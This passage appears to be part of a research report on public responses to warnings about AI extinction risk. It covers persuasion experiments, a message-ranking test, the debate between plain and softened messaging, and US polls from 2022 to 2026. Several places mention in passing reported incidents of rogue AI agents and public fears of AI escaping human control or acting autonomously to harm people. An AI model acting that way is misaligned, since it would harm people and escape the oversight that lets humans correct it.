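Kestin and Soares, Wilson and Field all measured opinion within minutes of the warning, which is when an effect is largest. No published randomised trial appears to have given some people a warning about extinction from AI and others something unrelated, then questioned both groups again weeks later. Trials of political persuasion give a rough idea of what such a follow-up would find.

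In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI model for about nine minutes on average. The conversations moved people 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale than a written message from the same model, which made them 41% more persuasive. This implies that the written message moved people by about 7 points, a useful benchmark for a good short text. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

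Other studies found less lasting effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of talking to an AI model fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at follow-up. The effect of talking to a human expert in persuasion fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a separate study, professional canvassers and an AI model asked people to donate to the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another chance to donate and detected no effect from either.

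If the 12-point shift among the Harvard newcomers faded at these rates, less than 1 point to about 5 points of it would be left. Warnings about AI might last longer than that, because some people take the book home and news about AI keeps reminding them of it. They might also fade faster if friends and family find the idea ridiculous, but nobody has measured either effect.

Testing whether the effect lasts would be fairly cheap. Suppose people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of about 28 points, and two estimates from the same person correlate at 0.7. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a lasting effect of 2 points would then need about 3,100 people, half of whom would read or watch something unrelated. In its funding appeal on Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for its message experiments, or about $8 each. At that price,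 recruiting 3,100 people would cost roughly $26,000, less than a thirteenth of what MIRI spent on advertising in 2025. Persuading them to come back would cost extra.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Most campaigners have already decided to warn people and want to know which warning to use. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers kept the messages similar in length so that longer ones would not have an advantage.

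They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or best-and-worst choice. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. The person picked the message that would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would be least likely to. A question might have looked like this (the messages here are invented as an illustration):

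- A. AI could replace most office workers in your town.
- B. Chatbots are forming secret relationships with children.
- C. Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.
- D. AI could help terrorists to build a biological weapon.

Suppose that someone reads four messages, A to D, and picks B as the most likely to make them act and C as the least likely. One advantage of the method is that these two quick choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between messages, leaving only the order of A and D unknown. Another is that people can't call every message very important, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

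The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. In Seismic's test, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it would score 700 ÷ 3,500, or +0.2. Random answers would give an average score of zero, because each message would be picked as best and as worst equally often.

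Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed closely by those about children, all three of which did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

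This is decent evidence that most people who see these messages side by side do not think the extinction message is the one most likely to make them act. Seismic concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", which is a much stronger claim than the method can support. The scores are relative because every question produces one best message and one worst. Some theme has to come first and another last, whether all six would make people act or none would. If a message about jobs led 6% of readers to sign a petition and a message about extinction led 5% to sign, an accurate ranking would still put extinction below jobs.

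The scoring also penalises messages that divide people. Suppose one person in ten finds an extinction warning the most compelling message, while half of the others find it far-fetched and pick it as the worst. The warning would score terribly, but it might still be the best way to recruit volunteers, because a small protest movement needs a few hundred very committed people more than it needs mild approval from everyone. The average score matters much more to a group that needs a majority of voters.

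Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, greatly lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. Different extinction messages could have done better or worse, although the researchers found that theme made more difference than presentation style.

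Finally, participants in the test had to predict what they would do, and people are not very good at this. In the researchers' own focus groups, for example, participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Yet jobs came first in the test. The researchers did not record whether anyone in the test signed anything or changed their beliefs about AI.

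Social Change Lab's randomised trial in Britain used a better design, which offered people a real petition. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 out of 100 on the group's index of how well each harm mobilised people. Environmental harms came first with 100, and jobs scored only 58. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, likewise found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulating it. Extinction has therefore ranked low in a second country and under a stronger method, but the ranking of everyday harms has changed. Campaigners have good reason to doubt that extinction mobilises the average person most, but they don't yet know which subject does.

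### The case for starting with everyday harms

Seismic wants campaigners to start with everyday harms, which people can picture in their own lives, such as lost jobs or harm to children. It offers three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail, but admits it has no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

People may dismiss warnings about extinction because they avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world and put the reminder out of mind. If the theory is right, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets attention and then provokes defences that lead people to dismiss it.

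Many studies support the theory, but the most careful replication failed. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had thought about their own deaths more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a project in which many laboratories repeated that experiment, could not reproduce the result, whether or not the original researchers helped design the replication. Supporters of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. Even if they are right, an effect this hard to detect is a weak basis for predicting how people will respond to a warning about AI.

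Seismic's own results don't fit the theory very well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they scored better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did very well, and the focus groups kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had talked at length with chatbots. If thoughts of death put people off, these subjects should have put them off too. At Harvard, none of the people who had heard little about the subject lowered their estimates after an hour of hearing that everyone might die. The experts who criticised Field's readings complained about evidence and extrapolation, which sounds more like ordinary disagreement than fear. None of this rules out a milder version of the theory, in which people who dislike the subject never click on the article or buy the book. The Harvard audience had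 chosen to come, and most of Wilson's readers were paid, so neither group is a good test of this.

The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Studies since the 1970s have shown that most people guess far too low when asked how large something that doubles every year will be in ten years. Even educated people who know about the bias do this. Seismic argues that this makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. This is plausible for warnings that depend on a rapid timetable, but it explains less about the basic warning. Wilson cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried about it little or not at all. If most people already expect AI to overtake them, a better sense of exponential growth would not worry them much more.

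Seismic's remaining reason is that people engage more with information, and remember it better, when they can connect it with their own lives. Everyone has had a job or been a teenager, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explains the ranking better than fear of death does, because it accounts for why jobs and children both ranked high. Seismic also argues that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could alarm people about nuclear war because many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

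However, a warning may seem personally irrelevant because of how it is written rather than because of its subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to make cuts to science funding feel personally relevant to Americans, most of whom oppose such cuts in principle but rarely feel their effects. About a third of the 1,007 participants spent six minutes using an AI tool to write a story in which they suffered from delayed medical care. Others read an expert's story about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, or used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. According to the paper's subtitle, the personalised stories "make distant policy risks feel close". The researchers measured this feeling separately from support for a policy. An AI safety organisation could use almost the same design to compare people who write about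 what would happen in their own town if humans lost control of AI with people who read a standard warning.

### The case for speaking plainly

Soares thinks softening the message is a serious mistake. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the danger as obvious and serious. He adds that speakers need not sound like members of a fringe group, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have expressed the same worry.

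Soares is particularly critical of people who fear superintelligence but talk about something else. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he and Yudkowsky give four objections to this approach. First, people are good at noticing when someone doesn't quite mean what they say, and arguments that the speaker privately considers secondary tend to sound slightly off. Second, hiding the real worry is usually unnecessary, because officials are more open to it than campaigners expect. Third, rules that deal with deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism won't prevent superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

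The objection about honesty applies directly to Seismic. Its researchers say openly that the early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want to build pressure over jobs and children partly because it could lead to rules against catastrophe. Unlike a trade union that campaigns about jobs because it cares about them, an organisation that does so because it fears extinction has to either explain its motive, which brings the subject back to extinction, or leave it unmentioned.

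Soares's evidence comes mostly from his own experience. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear materials. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also cites the advance praise for his book. Of the roughly seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one was too busy.

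Five out of seven is a surprisingly good result for a book with that title, and it surprised one of Soares's friends in AI policy too. But it is evidence about a small and unusual group of people. Soares acknowledges that celebrities he emailed without an introduction seldom replied, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. An endorser may also doubt the book's warning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but still thought the proposals deserved attention.

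Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He had noticed that national politicians who opposed AI regulation talked about competition with China or about protecting established companies, which he took as a sign that they had never understood that the issue was extinction. He asks why anyone who thought everybody was going to die would ask companies for annual reports. He accepts that he and the drafter each interpreted the same events to fit what they already believed, so the episode can't settle the argument.

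### What would decide between them

The two sides mostly describe different audiences. Seismic's test asked ordinary Americans to compare short, unattributed messages. Soares describes long conversations with officials and experts, who had time to ask questions and judge his sincerity. Both could be right, since extinction may be a poor subject for a petition but a good one for a private meeting. ControlAI's success in getting British parliamentarians to sign its statement suggests that talking plainly about extinction at least does no great harm in meetings, although nobody has compared those briefings with briefings about something milder.

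The Harvard study is about the only evidence that bears on Soares's approach with a wider audience. It shows that a blunt warning, delivered in person and at length, does not generally backfire with people who are willing to hear it. Nobody gave a gentler warning, so we can't tell whether one would have done worse. Seismic compared blunt messages with milder ones but left out the speaker, and Soares's main claim is about whether listeners trust the speaker. In Brodeur's experiment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. That bears somewhat on Soares's appeal to famous names, but not on his claim about sincerity.

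Soares's claim would be easy to test. A speaker who fears extinction could talk to one randomly chosen audience about superintelligence and to another about AI-assisted terrorism, and listeners could rate how honest the speaker seemed and how worried they felt. If Soares is right, the speaker should seem more honest when talking about superintelligence. If not, MIRI is giving up a more popular message without any benefit.

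Testing messages cannot resolve the organisations' disagreement about policy. Seismic hopes that public anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could later apply to more dangerous systems, though Seismic concedes that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. An organisation that mainly wants audits may not need to convince many voters that extinction is likely. MIRI and ControlAI want governments to ban superintelligence, which would mean giving up whatever benefits it might bring, and a voter worried only about jobs or chatbots has little reason to ask for that.

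## American opinion polls from 2022 to 2026

The experiments on spoken and written warnings cover people who agreed to listen or read. Evidence about everyone else comes mainly from opinion polls, most of which were run only once. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data, but three American series go back to 2023 or earlier. One measures concern about extinction, another measures awareness of the risk, and the third measures general wariness of AI.

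### Three series

The polling firm YouGov first asked about extinction in early April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. It asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. A question just before this one had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks", which could have made people more worried, so YouGov asked again a few days later in a new survey of 1,000 people. This time it put the question about a pause afterwards, included AI as one of nine threats, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned, so the earlier questions had probably made little difference.

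Concern then fell. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey that ended on 3 December 2024. The figure was 37% in March 2025. It then rose to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Concern was then back where it had started, three years after the open letter. The ten-point fall and the nine-point recovery are both too large to be sampling error, but the two-point rise after June 2025 could be.

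The national figure has probably risen since then. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44%, almost unchanged from 45%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so their rise alone would lift the 2023 national figure by nearly five points, to about 50%, unless moderates have become less worried.

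Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has measured awareness of AI as an extinction risk by asking Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. The share counted as aware rose from 7% to 34% over five surveys. Each survey had about 300 participants from Prolific, so each figure could easily be off by three to five points, but the two most recent rises, from 15% to 24% and then to 34%, are larger than chance would normally produce.

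The Observatory's 34% is probably too high for the country as a whole. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list of eleven, and only 16% picked robots or AI. Picking an answer from a list should be easier than thinking of one, yet 24% named AI in response to the Observatory's open question four months later. Prolific respondents spend a lot of time online and have probably heard more about AI than most people. The Observatory itself doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own and puts more weight on the trend.

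Pew Research Center (2026) asks the broadest question, which is whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, has a margin of error of 1.8 points, about half that of a typical YouGov survey.

| Year | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Existential Risk Observatory: name AI unprompted | Pew: more concerned than excited |
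|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | 7% (December) | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 12% (April) | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% (December) | 15% (April) | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 24% (December) | 50% |
| 2026 | 45% (April) | 34% | 52% (June) |

The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. But among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

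General wariness of AI is a poor guide to concern about extinction, because different people hold the two attitudes. In 2023, adults under 30 were the age group least likely to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI (42%, against 61% of people aged 65 and over). But they were twice as likely as the oldest group to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). YouGov also found more concern about extinction among frequent users of AI tools (63%) than among people who never used them (37%). An organisation looking for people who already worry about extinction should not just look for those who dislike AI.

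Awareness was slightly higher in April 2024 than a year earlier, while concern was falling. Someone can learn that experts fear extinction from AI, use a chatbot for a year without incident, and end up less worried than before. But the Observatory did no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, so awareness may also have dipped when concern was at its lowest.

### The polls of September and October 2026

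Pollsters asked about the subject again in September 2026, after incidents involving rogue AI agents and after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the warnings.

Politico published its poll first. The London firm Public First conducted it online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines these three groups in its headline, although people who see a moderate risk do not necessarily fear it. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Non-profit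 organisations may find it easier than AI leaders to convince that last group, because they have no product to sell.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. The YouGov question did not mention extinction, so respondents may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes.

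The highest figure came on 30 September in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of adults were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously. MIRI and ControlAI mainly warn about AI that escapes human control, so some of the 73% have a different danger in mind.

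The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published the last of these polls on 8 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

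All five polls found more caution than enthusiasm, but support for stopping AI development depended on what other options people were given. Politico in effect offered two options: 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option. This matters to MIRI, which wants a halt, because some of its apparent support disappears when people can choose a slowdown instead.

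### How the question changes the answer

In 2026 pollsters measured belief in the risk in several ways, and the results ranged from 17% to 73%.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April | 45% |
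| Named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | 34% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June | 27% |
| Almost certain that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September | 17% |

Some of the spread comes from changes in the news and differences between samples. But the spread was just as wide in 2023, when the surveys were only a few months apart. In April, 46% were concerned about extinction from AI and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, but only 12% named AI unprompted. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in an August YouGov survey of registered voters, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI *could* someday threaten the existence of the human race. Respondents could agree with that even if they thought the threat was unlikely or distant.

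Quinnipiac's wording has the same weakness. "Could potentially threaten" contains two hedges and a mild verb, while YouGov asks about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of humanity. The pollsters also treated undecided people differently. In YouGov's survey 18% were unsure, but only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out the undecided gives 54% and 74%, and narrows the gap from 28 points to 20. The rest of the gap is due to some mixture of wording, sampling and five months of alarming news. We can't separate these without a survey that asked both questions, so we can't conclude that concern rose from 45% to 73% over the summer.

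Merely naming a danger makes people more worried about it. Early in its second survey of April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about extinction from nuclear weapons is worried about extinction. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% concerned about AI a few weeks later, though a gap that small could be chance.

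Some people will say they are concerned about almost anything. In April 2023, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine threats listed. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes, aliens fell to 2%, while nuclear war stayed high at 55%. AI was in between at 16%, which suggests that many of the 43% who had been concerned about it two months earlier did not think it among the biggest threats. The two questions also measure different things, since someone can worry about AI and still think three other causes more likely. But the lower figure is the better guide for a campaigner who wants to know how many people hold a definite view.

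Even a sincere answer to YouGov's question is hard to interpret, because the wording "how concerned are you about the possibility" is ambiguous. One person may say they are very concerned because everyone would die, even though they think the chance of extinction is 1%. Another may say so because they think extinction will probably happen. A third may say so simply to express that human extinction would be terrible, whatever its probability.

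Conversely, people can think a threat likely without being concerned about it. In the April 2023 survey, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned. Some religious people presumably expect the end of the world without dreading it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%, but the same people didn't necessarily give both answers.

The ambiguity of "concerned" makes changes in poll results harder to interpret. If concern rises after a campaign, people may have come to think extinction more probable, or they may have thought for the first time about how bad it would be. Only the first would mean that they had accepted an argument like MIRI's. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem at Harvard by asking for a probability. Asking whether extinction is "likely" is better than asking whether people are "concerned", but people interpret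 "likely" differently, and most pollsters don't specify a date by which extinction would happen.

Wording does not always matter, though. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question quoted the open letter, and 60% when it quoted both the letter and its critics. These differences are small enough to be chance. The earlier survey, soon after the letter came out, had found 69% support using the version that quoted only the letter. The news or the surrounding questions seem to have made more difference than the arguments in the question.

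### Belief without salience

A politician who wants to be re-elected has more reason to care about salience, or how high voters rank an issue, than about whether voters believe in the danger. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

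Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two priorities, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did put AI there. About two-thirds of the people who ranked AI highly did not think it would probably kill everyone, so they must have cared about it for some other reason, such as jobs. Extinction warnings therefore explain little of the limited importance voters gave AI in early summer.

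Two per cent of registered voters is still over three million people, many times ControlAI's 180,000 email subscribers. The other quarter of the electorate, more than 40 million people, say they accept the conclusion that these organisations spend most of their effort arguing for. If those answers are sincere, persuading people that the danger is real is no longer the main difficulty, and campaigners should concentrate on getting believers to act. If the answers are mostly guesses, campaigners still have a lot of persuading to do. The alien invasion figure is a reason to suspect that many are guesses.

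Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. YouGov's spring 2026 survey is consistent with this, as 61% expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Jain also expects opinion to move quickly once that changes, and compares AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. On this view, a poll taken before a crisis is a poor guide to how voters will behave during one. That is plausible, but it also means that opinion would change mostly because of an event rather than a warning. Jain claims no certainty about any of this, and thinks that anyone who claims to know the political implications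 is lying.

Several poll questions that seem to measure the salience of AI don't show how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Before the November midterm elections, eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, roughly half about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. These answers usefully show that people rank human control above beating China, the reason Trump gives for not slowing down. But respondents didn't have to choose between AI and issues such as the cost of living, so their answers don't show whether AI would decide their vote.

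In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue. The disapproval is therefore less of an electoral threat to him than it would be if it benefited the Democrats.

### Whether the warnings moved the polls

The YouGov series began after the open letter of 2023, so it can't be used to measure the letter's effect. Any alarm the letter caused is already included in the first figure of 46%. Pew had asked its question before the letter, and the 14-point rise between its 2022 and 2023 surveys is the largest change in any of the three series. But ChatGPT also spread during that year, giving tens of millions of Americans their first experience of a capable chatbot. The Observatory's figure rose from 7% to 12% over a similar period, which is only just more than chance would explain. The warnings probably contributed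 to one or both of these rises, but there is no way to estimate how much from the polls.

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, after the open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern in general attitudes to AI, which improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Any effect the early warnings had on national opinion either wore off or was too small to offset people's growing familiarity with AI. The fall in concern matches the persuasion experiments, in which a single message lost most of its effect within weeks or months.

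Most of the recovery came between March and June 2025, before MIRI published its book that September. Answers to YouGov's questions about other effects of AI moved in almost the same way as answers about extinction.

| YouGov measure | March 2025 | June 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Very concerned about dependency on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
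| Very concerned about less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | 40% | 47% | 46% |

Concern rose on all six questions by five to seven points in three months, then stayed within two points of its new level. If extinction warnings had caused the rise, concern about extinction should have risen noticeably more than concern about face-to-face contact, which MIRI and ControlAI do not campaign about. It seems much more likely that Americans soured on AI generally and that extinction was one of many worries that grew. An unusually gloomy sample in June 2025 probably doesn't explain the rise. It would have raised all six figures at once, because the same people answered every question, but a different sample gave nearly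 the same answers in 2026.

The flat period after June 2025 is weaker evidence against the book, whose readers are too few to show up in a national poll.

Other polls also show that much of the worsening in opinion came before the warnings of September 2026. Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, 53% did. The warnings and incidents in between seem not to have changed how people view AI in their own lives. They may have changed views about human survival, but Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure for that question.

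Party politics seems to influence concern about extinction more than it did at first. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, as were Democratic and Republican voters. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points more concerned than conservatives, and Politico found that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, against 60% of Trump's. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, but that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. Warnings reached both sides, so they can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried. A simpler explanation is that the president supports the AI industry and dismisses the danger, and that many people take their view of a new issue from politicians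 they already trust or distrust. Campaigners may still benefit from the rise in concern, but if it depends on who is president, it could reverse after an election.

The strongest evidence for a recent effect is the Observatory's awareness figure, which rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% after the summer of 2026. Publicity should affect awareness most directly, since people can't name a danger they have never heard of. But the Observatory, even though it has an incentive to credit campaigning, thinks the more likely causes are faster AI progress and that summer's heavily reported rogue AI incidents. Years of warnings could still have mattered by giving journalists and readers a ready explanation for those incidents, but to test that we would need to know how people would have interpreted the same news without the warnings.

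## How warnings are received in different countries

Americans are more uneasy about AI than people almost anywhere else. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries and found that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Only Italians matched them, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), while the share in South Korea was 16%.

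These polls measure how people already feel, not how much a warning would change their feelings, so they don't show that Americans are the best audience for one. The 16% figure for South Korea fits two explanations. South Koreans might be calm because hardly anyone has told them that AI could cause extinction. A warning might then have a large effect, as it seemed to have on the newcomers who heard Soares at Harvard. Or they might have heard the argument and found it silly, in which case hearing it again would achieve little.

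Pollsters have measured concern about AI in dozens of countries, but almost nobody has compared how people in different countries respond to warnings. The only published comparison that deals with extinction from AI appears to be a small one by the Existential Risk Observatory.

### An experiment on Americans and Dutch people

In a December 2022 study for the Observatory, Alexia Georgiadis tested ten news items on 500 adults living in the United States or the Netherlands. Fifty participants read or watched each item and answered questions before and after. *Paper Summary* lists three English-language videos, four English-language articles and three Dutch newspaper articles. One video showed Elon Musk's warnings, another was by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and the third was a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. The English-language articles came from CNBC, Salon,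 Vox and the Washington Post. One of the Dutch articles came from AD and two came from Trouw.

Participants answered the Observatory's open question by listing three possible causes of extinction in order of probability. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI for the first time after the warning or moved it up their list. By this measure, an average of 40% became more aware, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

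The awareness result is less impressive than it looks, because participants were asked to name things that might wipe out humanity just after reading or hearing that AI might. Only about 7% had named AI beforehand, and more than half still left it off their lists minutes after the warning. Some of them may have accepted the argument but thought that climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic were all more likely.

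The 6.8-point rise in the estimates is more informative. The Harvard audience moved by a similar amount, 6.4 points, although it started at 50.5%. Two groups with very different levels of concern thus responded about equally. The studies differ in too many ways for this to be more than suggestive, and neither had a comparison group.

Support for government regulation was widespread among people who had become more aware, but it may have been just as widespread before. Support for military involvement in AI did not rise.

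Georgiadis also set out to test whether the country people lived in made a difference. The main findings in the summary are that videos worked better than articles, women responded more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree responded more than people with other levels of education. They do not include a difference between Americans and Dutch people. Georgiadis would presumably have mentioned a very large difference, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. If only the Dutch participants read the three Dutch articles, there were 150 of them and 350 Americans. A comparison of that size would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 13 percentage points in the share who became more aware.

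Even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret. None of the Dutch items was a video, and one of the Trouw articles was about the government's digital policy in The Hague. Dutch readers might have changed their views less because the articles were less alarming, rather than because the readers were Dutch. The choice of item clearly mattered, since the best and worst items were 38 points apart, while chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 21 points among ten equally good items with 50 people each.

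Another weakness is the sample, which Georgiadis recruited through Prolific. Peter Wildeford, a researcher who commented on the summary, warned that Prolific's unadjusted samples are quite liberal and highly educated. He said 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, compared with about 52% of Americans who voted for one of the two. Since graduates' views shifted more than other people's, the study probably overstates how much the general public would respond. Prolific is also an English-language website, so its Dutch users are presumably comfortable in English and used to English-language media. Their reactions may therefore be closer to Americans' than those of other Dutch people would be.

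### The groups that Seismic thinks are ready to act

The Seismic Foundation surveyed much larger and more representative samples, but it did not test how people respond to a warning. In June 2025 it polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives, and seldom as a problem in itself.

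AI's rank may have risen since. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That was more than chose immigration or energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The two results are not directly comparable, because the countries differ and because AI is bound to rank higher when people think about the next five years than about today's problems. Neither survey shows how many people had extinction in mind.

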